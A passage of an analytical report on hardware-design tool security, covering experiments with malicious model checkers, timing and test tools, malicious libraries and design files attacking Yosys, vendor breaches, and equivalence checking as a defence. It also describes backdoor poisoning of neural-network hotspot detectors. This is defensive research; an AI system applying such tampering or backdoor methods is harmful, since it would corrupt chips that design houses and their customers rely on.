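Basu and colleagues used SymbiYosys, an open-source model checker, to measure how many broken rules it would miss if it secretly examined fewer clock cycles than the engineer requested. Most of their test designs came from a public collection of trojans. One, an AES circuit, leaks eight bits of its key after receiving four particular inputs in a row. The rule for this circuit was that certain output bits must never reveal bits of the key.

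The team ran each test with limits from one to five cycles.

| Design | Lowest limit that caught the problem | Run time at that limit | Run time with one cycle less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 cycles | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| AES-T800 | 4 cycles | 27 seconds | 19 seconds |
| AES-T1100 | 4 cycles | 21 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Cortex-M0 | 4 cycles | 47 seconds | 27 seconds |
| RISC-T300 and RISC-T400 | Not caught at 5 | – | – |

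A tool that reported checking four cycles but checked only three would have missed the problem in both AES circuits and the Cortex-M0. The run time fell by 29% to 43%, which might alert an engineer who knew roughly how long the run should take. But a malicious tool could hide the difference by waiting before it reported its result, or reduce it by shortening the check for only one or two rules. To catch such a tool, Basu and colleagues propose planting a fault that only a full-length check would find.

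The trojans in the two RISC processors need more than 100 cycles to activate, so even an uncompromised tool would miss them in a five-cycle check. For a trojan with a long delay, the limit the engineer chooses could easily matter more than whether the tool applies it.

### Timing, test and debugging tools

A timing analyser checks whether a design is fast enough and identifies the paths with the least time to spare. The test-pattern generator uses this information to concentrate tests on those paths, where a manufacturing flaw that adds a tiny delay is most likely to cause a failure.

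Basu and colleagues studied what happens when this information is false. They couldn't modify the code of Synopsys's PrimeTime, so they gave it an altered cell library in which two kinds of gate appeared about four to eight times faster than they should. The resulting tests missed more of the small delays. The team estimated how many defective chips would pass the tests and plotted the difference the false library made. The chart's scale runs from 0 to 15%, but they give no exact figures.

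They didn't test the more obvious attack, in which the analyser approves a path that is too slow. Hashmat and colleagues describe one way to do this, using a corrupted software library to change timing values as the analyser reads them. They call this method speculative, and the three attacks they carried out all targeted synthesis. Such an analyser could do harm on its own, because layouts often contain slow paths until engineers fix them. The attack would be hard to keep secret, though, because the first chips would fail at their intended speed and the design house would want to know why the analyser had approved the slow paths.

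The team could modify the test-pattern generator itself, because Atalanta is open source. Their version looked for patterns that detect only one possible defect and spoiled up to five of them by changing a single bit in each. The text reports a drop of at most 1.17% in the share of defects covered, but the axes of the two charts end at 0.2% and 0.3%. A test engineer could overlook a drop of any of these sizes. The experiment used small standard circuits without registers, so the result may not hold for a large chip.

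A second version of the attack ignores defects only at gates that rarely switch, where a corrupt foundry would be most likely to put a trojan. Basu and colleagues also describe a tool that leaves some registers out of the scan chains, which test equipment uses to set and read the registers of a finished chip. They didn't test this attack because they had no suitable open-source tool.

The last target was a program that chooses which internal signals a chip records, so that engineers can debug the finished chip. A chip can record only a few signals, so the program picks those that reveal the most about the rest. For example, if the output of an AND gate is 1, all of its inputs must be 1. The team took a list of 32 signals from SigSeT, a free research tool, and replaced the two least useful with worse ones. Engineers could then reconstruct up to 3.8% fewer signal states, which might slow them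 down but would rarely hide a bug completely.

Basu and colleagues treat the model checker as a threat on its own, but say that the timing and test attacks depend on the foundry to put faults into the chip. This distinction seems unjustified, because any of these tools can do harm by hiding an accidental fault. Every large design has bugs, and every production run has some defects, so a weaker test lets more bad chips through even if the foundry is honest.

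An attacker needs a second corrupted party only for a specific goal, such as hiding a trojan at a chosen gate. An attack involving both parties seems unlikely, because Knechtel and colleagues consider a trojan very unlikely to enter at the foundry.

### Poisoned machine-learning models

Some newer layout checks use machine learning, so an attacker may be able to corrupt one without touching its code. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise hotspots, the places in a layout that are likely to print badly, because finding them by simulating the printing process takes a long time. Anyone who supplies training examples can influence what the networks learn.

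The attacker in this research is typically a layout engineer at the design house. The engineer doesn't control how the team builds or trains the hotspot-detection network, but contributes layouts to its training data. The attacker uses these layouts to plant a backdoor that makes the network overlook hotspots in any layout containing a certain shape. The network works normally on other layouts. *Bias Busters* (2020) is about making hotspot detectors resistant to such backdoors. It also cites work on small layout changes that fool a detector with no backdoor.

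The damage from this attack is limited. A missed hotspot leads to more defective chips but doesn't insert a trojan, and a design house that still simulated the final layout should find the hotspot. A supplier that wanted to corrupt its own detector wouldn't need to poison the data, because it could train the network however it liked. The attack would be more serious if a supplier trained one model on data from many sources and shipped it to every customer. Reviewers could read all of the tool's source code and still not find the backdoor, since it would be in the network's learned weights.

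The risk also depends on what the model does. If it suggests where to place the blocks on a chip, ordinary tools still check the layout, but if it replaces one of those checks, its errors may reach the foundry uncaught.

### Ranking the stages

Basu and colleagues end by ranking the stages. "Practical" means an attacker can launch the attack without help, and "stealthy" means the attack is hard to detect. The last column lists what else has to go wrong before the attack does harm, and is not part of their ranking.

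| Stage | Practical | Stealthy | Impact | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level synthesis | High | Yes | High | Nothing |
| Verification | High | Yes | High | The design already has a bug or trojan |
| Logic synthesis | High | No | Low | The equivalence check misses the change |
| Place and route | High | Yes | High | Sign-off reads a different netlist or layout |
| Timing analysis | Low | Yes | Medium | The chip has a slow path or a small defect |
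| Debugging of finished chips | Low | Yes | Low | A bug has reached the chip |
| Manufacturing test | Low | Yes | Low | The chip has a defect |

The rating for place and route needs the most revision. It is fair if nobody compares the netlist used in the equivalence check with the one used in LVS. If both checks use the same netlist, a trojan from the layout tool is about as easy to catch as one from the synthesis tool, so its rating should also be low. The crosstalk and power attacks are still possible and should keep the medium rating that Basu and colleagues gave them.

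Logic synthesis probably deserves more than "low", because the experiments with unspecified behaviour and false libraries produced changes that an equivalence checker accepted.

The ranking also leaves out LVS tools, because its verification row covers only model checkers. LVS forces a malicious layout tool to put its trojan in the netlist, where the equivalence checker can find it. If the LVS tool ignored the trojan's extra transistors, the layout tool could leave them out of the netlist, and the trojan would pass both checks. For most advanced chips, this would require a corrupted copy of Siemens' Calibre as well as a corrupted layout tool from Synopsys or Cadence, and Calibre would have to ignore the same transistors that the layout tool added.

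## Observed weaknesses, bugs and break-ins affecting design tools

In these experiments, the researchers gave themselves control of a tool and then studied what they could do with it. A real attacker would first have to gain that control. Flaws found in real tools, and break-ins that suppliers have admitted, give some idea of how hard that would be.

### Borrowed code in open-source tools

In an October 2026 Purdue University study, Hashmat and colleagues examined ten open-source design tools, from high-level synthesis to manufacturing test. They ran each tool on a small job and recorded which files it opened and which other programs it started. They also searched the build scripts and compiled code for software libraries, which are ready-made code shared by many programs and are unrelated to cell libraries.

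All ten tools ran with an ordinary user's permissions, and none opened a network connection. This is only mildly reassuring, because those permissions are enough to read and change a design. According to the study's text, 80% of the tools could run external scripts or programs, but its table shows only five of the ten.

A program can load a shared library when it runs, or its developers can build the library's code into it (static linking). The study measured how much of each kind of library code came from third parties.

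| Tool | Job | Third-party share of shared libraries | Third-party share of functions, from static linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | Logic synthesis | 62% | 90% |
| ABC | Logic optimization | 17% | 0% |
| OpenLane | Complete design flow | 58% | 0% |
| OpenSTA | Timing analysis | 11% | 5% |
| OpenTimer | Timing analysis | 13% | 0.2% |

The 90% figure for Yosys is clearly not typical, and it seems to depend on what counts as third-party. Yosys includes a copy of ABC, which does much of its optimization, and the study lists ABC as an outside library. One passage attributes the 90% to that copy rather than to Yosys. So the figure shows that other people wrote most of the code, but not that most of it is obscure or neglected.

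Some of the code looks neglected. Several libraries were versions that nobody had updated for more than a decade, and the libraries in Yosys had nine known vulnerabilities with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. But a vulnerability matters only if the tool uses the affected part of the library. Yosys, for example, calls only nine functions from the compression library zlib.

The study didn't examine any commercial tools. It cites a 2024 Synopsys report that found at least one known vulnerability in 84% of audited codebases, but that figure isn't specific to design tools.

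### From 717 routes to three working attacks

Hashmat and colleagues derived the 717 attack routes in the Purdue threat model fairly mechanically from attacks described in nine published surveys, four about software and five about chips. They sorted these into seven kinds of software attack, eight capabilities that such attacks can provide, and eight kinds of chip attack. They then recorded which could lead to which, at what design stage, and whether the result would harm integrity, confidentiality or availability. A short logic program listed every complete chain. In one chain, an attacker exploits a weak configuration, gains some control over the synthesis tool and uses it to tamper with the design.

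They then compared the chains with 50 facts from their examination of the tools, such as an outdated library or a tool that runs scripts without checking them. This produced 60 high ratings, 346 medium and 311 low. The ratings measure how much supporting evidence the researchers found, not how likely an attack is to succeed, so an attack with a low rating might still be easy. The total also depends on how finely one divides the categories, since the same attack at two design stages counts twice.

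The team's own experiments show that the ratings are a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. The first attack the team built worked, although it wasn't among the 60 highly rated routes. Of those, 30 threaten integrity and 30 threaten availability, while this attack steals a design, which threatens confidentiality.

All three working attacks targeted Yosys:

- **Theft:** The team replaced zlib with a malicious copy. When Yosys opened a compressed design file, the library saved a copy of the design elsewhere.
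- **Disruption:** A malicious library gave Yosys an empty or fake file instead of the real RTL, so synthesis produced no usable netlist.
- **Tampering:** Another library added a line to the RTL as Yosys read it. The line asked for a gate that doesn't exist, which produced a malformed netlist and made the later steps fail.

The tampering attack broke the netlist but didn't hide a trojan in it, and any engineer would notice that timing analysis and layout had stopped working. A more careful attacker could presumably use the same method to add working logic. As with an edited script, an equivalence checker should catch the added logic only if it reads the original RTL, and it may miss it if it loads the same malicious library.

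These attacks also assume that a malicious library is already on the machine that runs the tool. An intruder with that much access at a design house could edit the scripts instead, so the method matters more at a supplier.

### Design files that attack the tool

An attacker may be able to break into a user's computer with only a malicious design file. In *HeisenTrojans* (2023), Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues fuzzed six open-source tools, including Yosys and two simulators, for flaws that such a file could exploit. They found 37 distinct bugs and judged that 12 would let an attacker run code on the user's machine. They reported that 83% of the tools, or five of the six, had a bug of this kind, but their table appears to support only four.

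The team built a complete attack on one synthesis tool, which they don't name. The tool miscalculated how much space was left in a block of memory, so a specially written design could overwrite nearby data and take control of the tool. The team's attack only printed a harmless message.

The circuit in such a file can be ordinary, so no check of the finished chip would find anything wrong. An attacker could hide the harmful part in a purchased circuit block, which may be very long or arrive encrypted. Mavurapu and colleagues acknowledge that taking over the whole computer would require a second flaw, in the operating system. But the attacker may not need to, because code running inside the tool can usually change whatever the tool's user can, including the design and the scripts.

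A popular licensed block could therefore carry an attack into many design houses without a break-in at any tool supplier. The study doesn't show that this would work on commercial tools, which it didn't cover because fuzzing is slow and unreliable without the source code. The suppliers probably fuzz their own products, but these are huge programs that read complicated files, and it would be surprising if they had no such flaws.

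In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi (2025) found a way to exploit a design tool's bugs without taking control of the tool. They ran randomly generated circuits in several simulators and looked for differences in the results. This uncovered 31 new bugs in four open-source tools, including 20 translation errors, in which a tool turned correct RTL into a design that behaved differently.

An attacker can hide a backdoor by exploiting an error in how a synthesis tool translates RTL into a netlist. Suppose a piece of RTL should always output 0, but the tool wrongly builds a circuit that outputs 1. The attacker adds a backdoor that works only when this output is 1. Anyone who reads or simulates the RTL will conclude that the backdoor can never turn on, but in the netlist it is always on. Solt and Razavi used this method on CVA6, an open-source processor, to let ordinary programs read memory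 reserved for the operating system.

The attacker here writes part of the design and exploits a bug that the tool's supplier left in by accident. In their slides, Solt and Razavi call these constructions nearly undetectable. That claim seems too strong if the bug is in the synthesis tool, because an equivalence checker that reads the RTL correctly should detect that the netlist differs.

A backdoor that relies on a tool bug is more convincing if the bug is in the simulator. The RTL then contains a working backdoor, but the simulator wrongly shows it as switched off. Synthesis translates the backdoor correctly, so the netlist matches the RTL and the equivalence check passes. Running a second simulator from another supplier would help, as long as it didn't have the same bug.

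### Wrong circuits by accident

Researchers have also looked for translation errors in commercial tools, mostly those for FPGAs. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, generated random RTL, synthesized it and used an equivalence checker to compare the netlist with the RTL. In 18,000 hours of processor time, they got wrong netlists from Yosys and from two Xilinx tools, Vivado and the older XST, but none from Intel's Quartus Prime. They reported seven distinct errors, four in Yosys and three in Vivado. In one, Vivado incorrectly extended a one-bit number to two bits, so a comparison gave the wrong answer.

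Newer studies have found more bugs in FPGA synthesis tools, in addition to those Saravanan and colleagues found in Yosys with their fuzzer. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang (2025) reported 15 bugs after five months of testing Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, and the developers confirmed nine of them as new. The method in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) found 16 bugs in three months, 12 of them confirmed.

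Layout tools have similar bugs. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, gave Vivado's layout program 57,316 random netlists. In about 3.3% of cases, or roughly 1,900, the output circuit didn't match the input. They isolated two bugs, both in steps that simplify the logic. AMD, which now owns Vivado, has fixed one but had not yet confirmed the other.

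Vivado had these bugs even though it was certified for use in safety-critical electronics. But the 3.3% is probably far higher than the rate for real designs, because the team deliberately included types of netlists that synthesis tools don't normally produce. The test also couldn't detect mistakes in the placement and wiring themselves, such as two signals sharing one connection.

The study most relevant to the three big suppliers is *Who checks the checkers?*, in which Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial programs that check RTL against a specification in a C-like language. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell such programs, but licence restrictions prevented the team from naming the ones it tested.

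The team generated small programs that always produce the same number, then used each checker to test whether the program matched RTL that outputs that number. They found 16 bugs, nine of which made a checker accept something it should have rejected. In one case, a checker that was supposed to compare every bit accepted an integer 1 as equal to a floating-point 1, although computers store the two differently. All the bugs involved a combination of features, which suggests that the suppliers' own tests mostly cover one feature at a time.

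High-level synthesis depends heavily on this kind of checker. The results don't directly apply to Formality or Conformal when they compare RTL with a netlist, but they show that products with a reputation for mathematical certainty can give wrong answers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), whose author worked on the tests, reports that the suppliers have since confirmed and fixed several of the bugs. However, the author is not fully convinced that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice.

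### What accidental errors show about deliberate ones

In the work on synthesis tools, equivalence checks exposed the wrong netlists, and would have caught them just as well if someone had caused the errors on purpose. But Herklotz and Wickerson write that teams with large designs often skip post-synthesis checks or leave them until late in the project because they take so long. Makers of expensive AI chips have much more reason to run them, since they can't reprogram a finished chip.

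Herklotz and Wickerson used Yosys to prepare designs for the equivalence check, so when they tested Yosys itself, a mistake in how it read the RTL could affect both the netlist and the check. One solution was to compare the Yosys netlist with one from another synthesis tool. A supplier whose synthesis tool and equivalence checker use the same code to read RTL could have this problem without malice.

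Fuzzing gives much weaker evidence about deliberate tampering than about accidental bugs. If all 57,316 netlists in the Vivado experiment had come out right, one could be about 95% confident that the tool gets fewer than 1 in 19,000 such netlists wrong. But a malicious tool that alters only one company's chip would also have passed every test. Ordinary bugs tend to be found because many users run into them, whereas a careful attacker would choose a trigger that almost nobody runs into.

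A deliberate flaw could also look like an ordinary bug. If a researcher reported it, the supplier would fix it, and probably nobody would investigate how it got there. There is no sign that any of the bugs above were deliberate, but bug reports would rarely reveal it if one was.

### Security advisories and break-ins at Synopsys

Flaws in open-source tools are easy to count because they are public. The bugs that Solt and Razavi found received 25 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Synopsys keeps new vulnerability reports confidential until the flaw is public or a remedy is available. It tells affected customers about confirmed security issues through SolvNet Plus, its customer website. This gives customers time to update, but a short list of public advisories would therefore be poor evidence that a commercial tool has few flaws.

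The most relevant known break-in affected the system Synopsys uses to deliver products to customers. Synopsys (2015) announced in November 2015 that an outsider had gained access to its design tools, circuit blocks and licence files on that system. The access began in July and went unnoticed until October. The company said that the intruder had not reached any customer designs in the system and that it had no indication of access to its other systems. It hired the security firm Mandiant to help investigate and notified the police.

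The licence files suggest that the intruder wanted to use or sell the software without paying, a possibility the announcement mentions. The announcement doesn't say whether the intruder could also have replaced any of the products, and there is no evidence that this happened. Even so, an outsider spent about three months in a system from which design houses download their tools, and an attacker who wanted to tamper with those tools would want the same access. Synopsys later warned investors that an attack on its software could cause errors in its customers' work.

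EEJournal (2015) reports that when Synopsys told individual customers about the break-in, some were sympathetic because they had suffered similar attacks.

Synopsys said in its December 2025 annual report that it knew of no material security breach since 2015, according to Board Cybersecurity's *SYNOPSYS INC 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025). The statement doesn't rule out undetected breaches or ones too small to be "material", which roughly means important enough to matter to investors.

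At least one more incident soon followed. Synopsys' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 1 April, told recipients that a recent incident had affected their personal information, which might include social security numbers, bank details and health insurance information. The letter doesn't mention design tools or customers' designs.

In July 2026 a previously unknown ransomware group called D1R claimed to have broken into Synopsys through a flaw in its website. The group said it had taken a customer database with 40,000 entries and used it to attack the German engineering company Bosch. SC Media's *Synopsys denies data breach claims by new ransomware group D1R* (2026) reports that Synopsys investigated and found no evidence of a breach. A screenshot the group offered as proof seemed to come from a public user manual.

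The group's claims had some substance. According to CAN in Automation's *M_CAN in dark web*, Bosch later confirmed that details of its M_CAN design, a circuit block for the networks that connect electronics in cars, had appeared on the dark web. This doesn't show that the details came from Synopsys, and Bosch's experts said the leak created no security risk for products that use the block.

None of these incidents involved a known change to a design tool. They all concern Synopsys, but this is not good evidence that Cadence and Siemens are more secure, because companies differ in what they detect and disclose.

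### Three attacks on other software

Attackers have corrupted other widely used software before the vendor shipped it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's network management software while its build system was compiling it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the signed update, but the attackers then broke into only about a hundred companies and a handful of US government agencies. The attack shows that a clean source code review and a valid signature don't protect customers from a corrupted build system, and that attackers sometimes infect many customers to reach a few.

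The 2015 XcodeGhost attack is closer to the problem with design tools. Developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming software, from unofficial sites, and these copies added malicious code to the apps built with them. Some of the apps, including a version of WeChat, got through Apple's review. So a corrupted tool can change many companies' products without their knowledge, although these developers could have avoided it by downloading the official version.

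The third case, from 2024, involved xz, a small compression library that many Linux systems include. Someone spent about two years earning its maintainer's trust, then hid a backdoor targeting remote logins in the official release. An engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and found the backdoor before it had reached most users. Hashmat and colleagues modelled their disruption attack on part of the xz attack. The case shows that an attacker can enter a large system through a minor dependency, and that discovery may depend on luck.

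All three attacks changed software that runs on ordinary computers, where an investigator can examine the program and compare it with a clean copy. They show that an attacker can realistically corrupt a supplier's build or delivery system, but they are much weaker evidence that the attacker could then put a useful trojan into an unfamiliar chip.

### What the lack of known cases is worth

No one has publicly documented a commercial design tool that secretly altered a customer's chip. How strongly this counts as evidence against such attacks depends on how likely they are to become public. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 12% for twenty attacks and 90% for one. The 10% is a guess, but with any similar figure, the lack of documented cases is decent evidence against frequent attacks and almost no evidence against a single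 careful one.

The real chance that the trojan would become public may well be lower than 10%. A design house would have to notice it, trace it to the tool and decide to disclose it publicly, which could frighten its customers. The tool's licence might also restrict what the design house could publish about the tool.

A crude attack on many companies would probably have surfaced by now if it had been going on for long, because dozens of verification teams would have had a chance to find it and outside researchers study some chips for years. An attack that used a shared tool to target one company's chip might not have surfaced.

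## Checking a tool's output with independent tools

A targeted attack might never become public, so a design house has to check its tools' output itself. Its best check on a synthesis or layout tool is equivalence checking. The protection this gives depends on the method's limits and on who supplied the checking program.

### How equivalence checking works

The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Equivalence*, a set of course notes, lists faults in design tools among the reasons why two versions of a circuit may differ, along with engineers' manual edits. The usual procedure, which also appears in the slides *robust latch mapping for combinational equivalence checking*, goes like this:

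1. The checker reads both versions. If one of them is RTL, the checker first translates it into plain, unoptimized gates.
2. It matches each register in one version with a register in the other.
3. It cuts both circuits at the registers. The value that a register holds now counts as an input, and the value that it will store next counts as an output. Only logic without memory remains between the cuts.
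4. It gives both versions the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter.
5. It asks a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, for an input that makes any of these gates output 1.

The solver may find such an input, prove that none exists, or run out of time. If none exists and both versions start with the same values in their registers, they will behave the same in every later clock cycle.

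Suppose the RTL describes a circuit that outputs 1 if a 64-bit number is odd. The correct output is just the number's last bit, x₀. A malicious synthesis tool adds a trigger, T, which is 1 only for one secret number and flips the output when it is 1. The netlist then computes x₀ ⊕ T, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. The miter compares the two outputs:

x₀ ⊕ (x₀ ⊕ T) = T

So the circuits differ exactly when T is 1, which happens only when 64 conditions, one for each bit, all hold. The solver starts from T = 1 and works backwards, which fixes every bit and reveals the secret number without having to guess 64-bit numbers. Even without the simplification above, it only has to try both values of x₀. Random tests would almost certainly miss this trigger.

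The checker can still catch a trojan that waits on a hidden counter, because the solver can set the counter's registers to any value. The counter also adds registers that have no partner in the RTL, which the checker lists as unmatched. A counter that goes off after an hour at 1 GHz has to reach 3.6 trillion, which takes 42 registers. Engineers have to go through the list because uncompromised synthesis tools also copy, merge and remove registers, but 42 extra registers that feed one another would be hard to explain.

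The open-source tool Yosys can run a small check of this kind with a few commands. A script from Libre-Chip copies a design, transforms one copy, joins the two in a miter (a circuit that compares their outputs) and uses Yosys to try to prove that they are equivalent. The script demonstrates the method well, but it isn't an independent check, because Yosys both makes the change and checks it.

Commercial checkers can handle much larger circuits. According to a 2004 paper cited by Basu and colleagues, Synopsys's Formality could check a million-gate design in under an hour. This speed is possible partly because the two versions of a design usually resemble each other. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes a common technique, SAT sweeping, in which the checker simulates both circuits to find internal wires that seem to carry the same values, proves that they do, and merges them. It works from the inputs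 towards the outputs, so the final proof that the outputs match is often small.

### Where the method gets weaker

Matching registers fails when the synthesis tool has moved them, an optimization called retiming. For example, the RTL may store two bits in two registers and then combine the bits with an AND gate. The tool can instead combine the bits first and store the result in one register. The circuit behaves the same after the first cycle, but the registers no longer correspond one to one.

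Synthesis tools can help the checker by recording what they did. *Providing guidance to an equivalence checker when a design contains retimed registers*, a patent, describes codes that relate each moved register to one in the original design. These hints come from the tool being checked, so a check that uses them is not fully independent. They are safe to use if the checker proves each one first, but if it accepts them without proof, a malicious synthesis tool could use a false hint to hide a change. A rival supplier's checker may also be unable to read the hints, which gives a design house a reason to buy both tools from one company. A design house can avoid the problem by turning off retiming in the most sensitive blocks, though this makes them slower.

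Multipliers are difficult because there are many ways to add up the partial results of a multiplication, so two correct multipliers may have few internal wires in common. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes a set of 20 equivalence problems, most of which compare 16-bit multipliers. The baseline solver solved none of the four problems that the study used for validation.

A fast program can test a 16-bit multiplier on every possible pair of inputs, because there are only about 4.3 billion. A 32-bit multiplier has about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, which is far too many to try. AI accelerators do much of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so testing every pair should work for many of their multipliers. It won't work for the circuits that add up long lists of products, because those circuits have many more inputs.

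Researchers have found ways to make the problem easier to solve. *ReVEAL* identifies which standard architecture a multiplier uses in each of its three stages, then compares it with an already verified multiplier of the same architecture from a library. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) rewrites the joined circuits in a more symmetrical form before the solver starts.

An attacker could hide a trigger behind a calculation that is difficult to run backwards. The solver might not find the trigger value, but it also couldn't prove that the circuits match. The check would then end without an answer, and the design house is safe only if it treats that as a failure. A team close to its deadline may be tempted to simulate the unfinished part instead, and simulation would miss a rare trigger.

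Unspecified values are a separate problem, because a checker can be right to accept whatever the synthesis tool chose for them.

Engineers can also weaken the check through their own instructions. They may tell the checker to assume that test mode is off, to skip the inside of a memory block, or to ignore a difference that someone has already explained. Popryho and colleagues planted trojan-like patterns in large netlists and used such instructions to confirm that the circuits still worked normally. They fixed each trigger at its inactive value and excluded all logic outside the edited region. Every netlist they kept passed the equivalence check.

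This was sensible for their purpose, but it shows that one line in a script can turn a mismatch into a pass. They also set the test-mode signals to 0, and a trojan that works only in test mode would pass any check that makes the same assumption. These instructions are readable, unlike a netlist, so someone who didn't write them should review the list before the final check.

### A chain of independent checks

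Basu and colleagues recommend buying design tools from one supplier and the tools that check their output from another. The table applies this idea to each step. Suppliers rarely publish prices, so the last column describes the kind of work involved.

| What to check | Independent check | Possible supplier | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTL to netlist | Equivalence check against the archived RTL | Cadence or Siemens for a Synopsys netlist | Faults already in the RTL, unspecified behaviour, leaks through power consumption | A licence, computing time, and work on unmatched registers |
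| Netlist to layout | Equivalence check of the final netlist, then LVS with that same netlist | Siemens for LVS, and for the equivalence check any company that didn't make the layout tool | Wires too close together, a weak power grid, a false library | Little, if the design house already runs both checks |
| Cell library | Comparison of each gate's transistors with its description | Cadence for a Synopsys library | False timing data, files that someone swaps later | One run for each release, plus access to the gates' full layouts |
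| Timing | New wire calculations and timing analysis from the final layout | Cadence for a design that passed PrimeTime | Errors in shared timing models, small differences that look normal | A second licence and work to reconcile the results |
| Power supply | New voltage analysis from the final layout | Cadence or Siemens for a design that passed RedHawk | Voltage drops during activity that nobody simulated | A second licence and a lot of computing time |
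| Test patterns | Simulation of the patterns on a netlist with known defects | Siemens for patterns from a Synopsys tool | Trojans already in the netlist, kinds of defect that the simulator doesn't model | Mostly computing time |

The checks in the first two rows are the most important for hardware trojans because they test what the circuit computes. The timing analyser's results and the test patterns also need a second tool. Basu and colleagues point out that no later step in the design flow checks them, so an error in either may stay hidden until the chips are in use.

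The essential check is the last one, on the exact files that go to the foundry. A design house doesn't need to repeat all of these checks every time it runs a tool, but earlier checks are still worthwhile because a mismatch found in the final week could delay the whole chip.

One way to check a finished chip is to take it apart and compare it with the layout. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as effective but costly. The comparison cannot expose a layout that was already wrong, because the chip and the layout would match.

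### How often companies already mix suppliers

Chip designers normally run LVS with a tool from a different vendor than their synthesis tool. If Synopsys's Design Compiler has 84% of its market and Siemens's Calibre has over 85% of its own, at least 69% of the market must use both, though these are shares of revenue and may not match shares of users. Many Cadence customers probably mix vendors for timing too. Synopsys's PrimeTime has such a large share that most users of Cadence's Innovus presumably get their final timing results from it.

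There is much less evidence about equivalence checking, where mixing vendors matters most. There seems to be no public figure for how many design houses use one vendor's checker on a netlist produced by another's tool. Synopsys's claim that about two-thirds of 3-nanometre designs used its flows exclusively suggests that many don't mix vendors this way, if "flow" includes the checker.

Researchers use checkers from the same vendor as their synthesis tool and from other vendors. Basu and colleagues used Synopsys for synthesis and Cadence for layout, and their diagram of an industrial flow names Cadence's Conformal as the checker after synthesis. Popryho and colleagues used Synopsys's Design Compiler and followed a Synopsys document on Formality for their equivalence checks. But university researchers don't buy tools under the same conditions as Nvidia or Broadcom, so this is weak evidence about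 industry.

A company that buys AI chips in large numbers could ask the design house which vendor's program compared the final netlist with the RTL. The design house could answer while revealing almost nothing about the chip.

### What independence is worth

A simple formula shows why the supplier of the checker matters. Suppose a synthesis tool is corrupt with probability *p*. If it is, the checker shares the corruption with probability *r* and hides the change. An honest checker misses the change with probability *q*. The chance of undetected harm is then:

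p[r + (1 − r)q]

The first term in the brackets covers a corrupt checker, and the second covers an honest one that fails. With invented values of *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, the results are:

| Chance that the checker shares the corruption (*r*) | Chance of undetected harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.000975, or about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00145, or about 1 in 700 |
| 0.5 | 0.00525, or about 1 in 190 |
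| 1 | 0.01, or 1 in 100 |

With no check, the chance would be 1 in 100. A fully independent checker reduces it by a factor of 20, but a checker with a 50% chance of sharing the corruption reduces it by slightly less than half. In that second case, halving *q*, the chance that an independent checker misses the corruption, lowers the risk by only about 2%. Halving *r*, the chance that the checker shares the corruption, lowers it by about 45%.

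The right value of *r* depends on the attacker. For two Synopsys tools, it could be high if the attacker controls the system that delivers both, and is probably lower if the attacker is a rogue employee who works on only one of them. If the attacker is inside the design house, *r* may be high even for tools from rival companies, because the same servers and scripts run them. Mixing suppliers gives little protection against that attacker unless the checker runs somewhere else.

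A single value for *q* is also misleading, because *q* depends on the kind of change. It should be close to zero for a simple trigger in fully specified logic, and close to one for a change that the RTL permits. An attacker who knows the checks will choose a permitted change. Adding a third supplier's checker helps less than one might expect because, in practice, two honest checkers would both accept the same permitted change. The probability that both miss a change would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, only if they missed changes independently.

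### What rival tools still share

Two programs from competing suppliers can still have a good deal in common:

- **Cell libraries.** Both tools usually read the same description of each gate, so a false entry misleads both.
- **Parsers and other borrowed code.** A parser is the part of a program that reads the design files. Suppliers can license one from the same outside company, or include the same open-source library.
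- **File formats.** If a format leaves something unclear, both tools may interpret it in the same wrong way.
- **Operating systems.** An intruder who controls the operating system can change any tool on the machine, or the files that it reads.
- **AI models.** Agents from different suppliers may use the same language model, which could make the same mistake in a design and in its tests.

Sharing a component doesn't always defeat the check. An accidental bug in a shared compression library would most likely crash both tools or have no effect. But if a shared component changed the RTL as both tools read it, as the malicious library did in the Purdue experiment with Yosys, the tools would agree on the wrong design. Keeping an uncompressed copy of the RTL for the checker would prevent that particular attack.

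The design house can remove some of these links fairly cheaply by getting the library through a separate route, verifying it cell by cell, and running the checker on a different machine with a different administrator. It has much less control over licensed code inside the tools, but it can ask each supplier for a list of third-party components and compare the lists.

### When two tools disagree

Basu and colleagues worry that if two suppliers' tools give different results, the design house can't be sure which to trust. This is less of a problem for equivalence checking than it sounds, because the checker reports an input that causes the mismatch. In the odd-number example, the engineer can simulate the RTL and the netlist with the secret number as input and see one output 1 and the other 0. If the reported mismatch is false, the simulations will agree.

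A pass is harder to confirm than a failure, because there is no counterexample to test. The specialised solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* report a counterexample only after testing it against the formula. When they report that none exists, some of them also provide a proof certificate that a separate program can check.

Disagreements about timing take more work to resolve, because even two uncompromised analysers rarely give exactly the same delays. Engineers can compare a path gate by gate until they find where the results diverge, then simulate that small part at transistor level. A compromised tool could be designed to keep its errors within the range of normal disagreement, which would limit the damage but not prevent it. In the Cornell sorter, a true delay about 7% longer than reported would have used up all the spare time on the slowest path.

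The design house can act before it knows which tool is wrong. It can hold back the layout until it has an explanation, and use a third tool if the first two still disagree.

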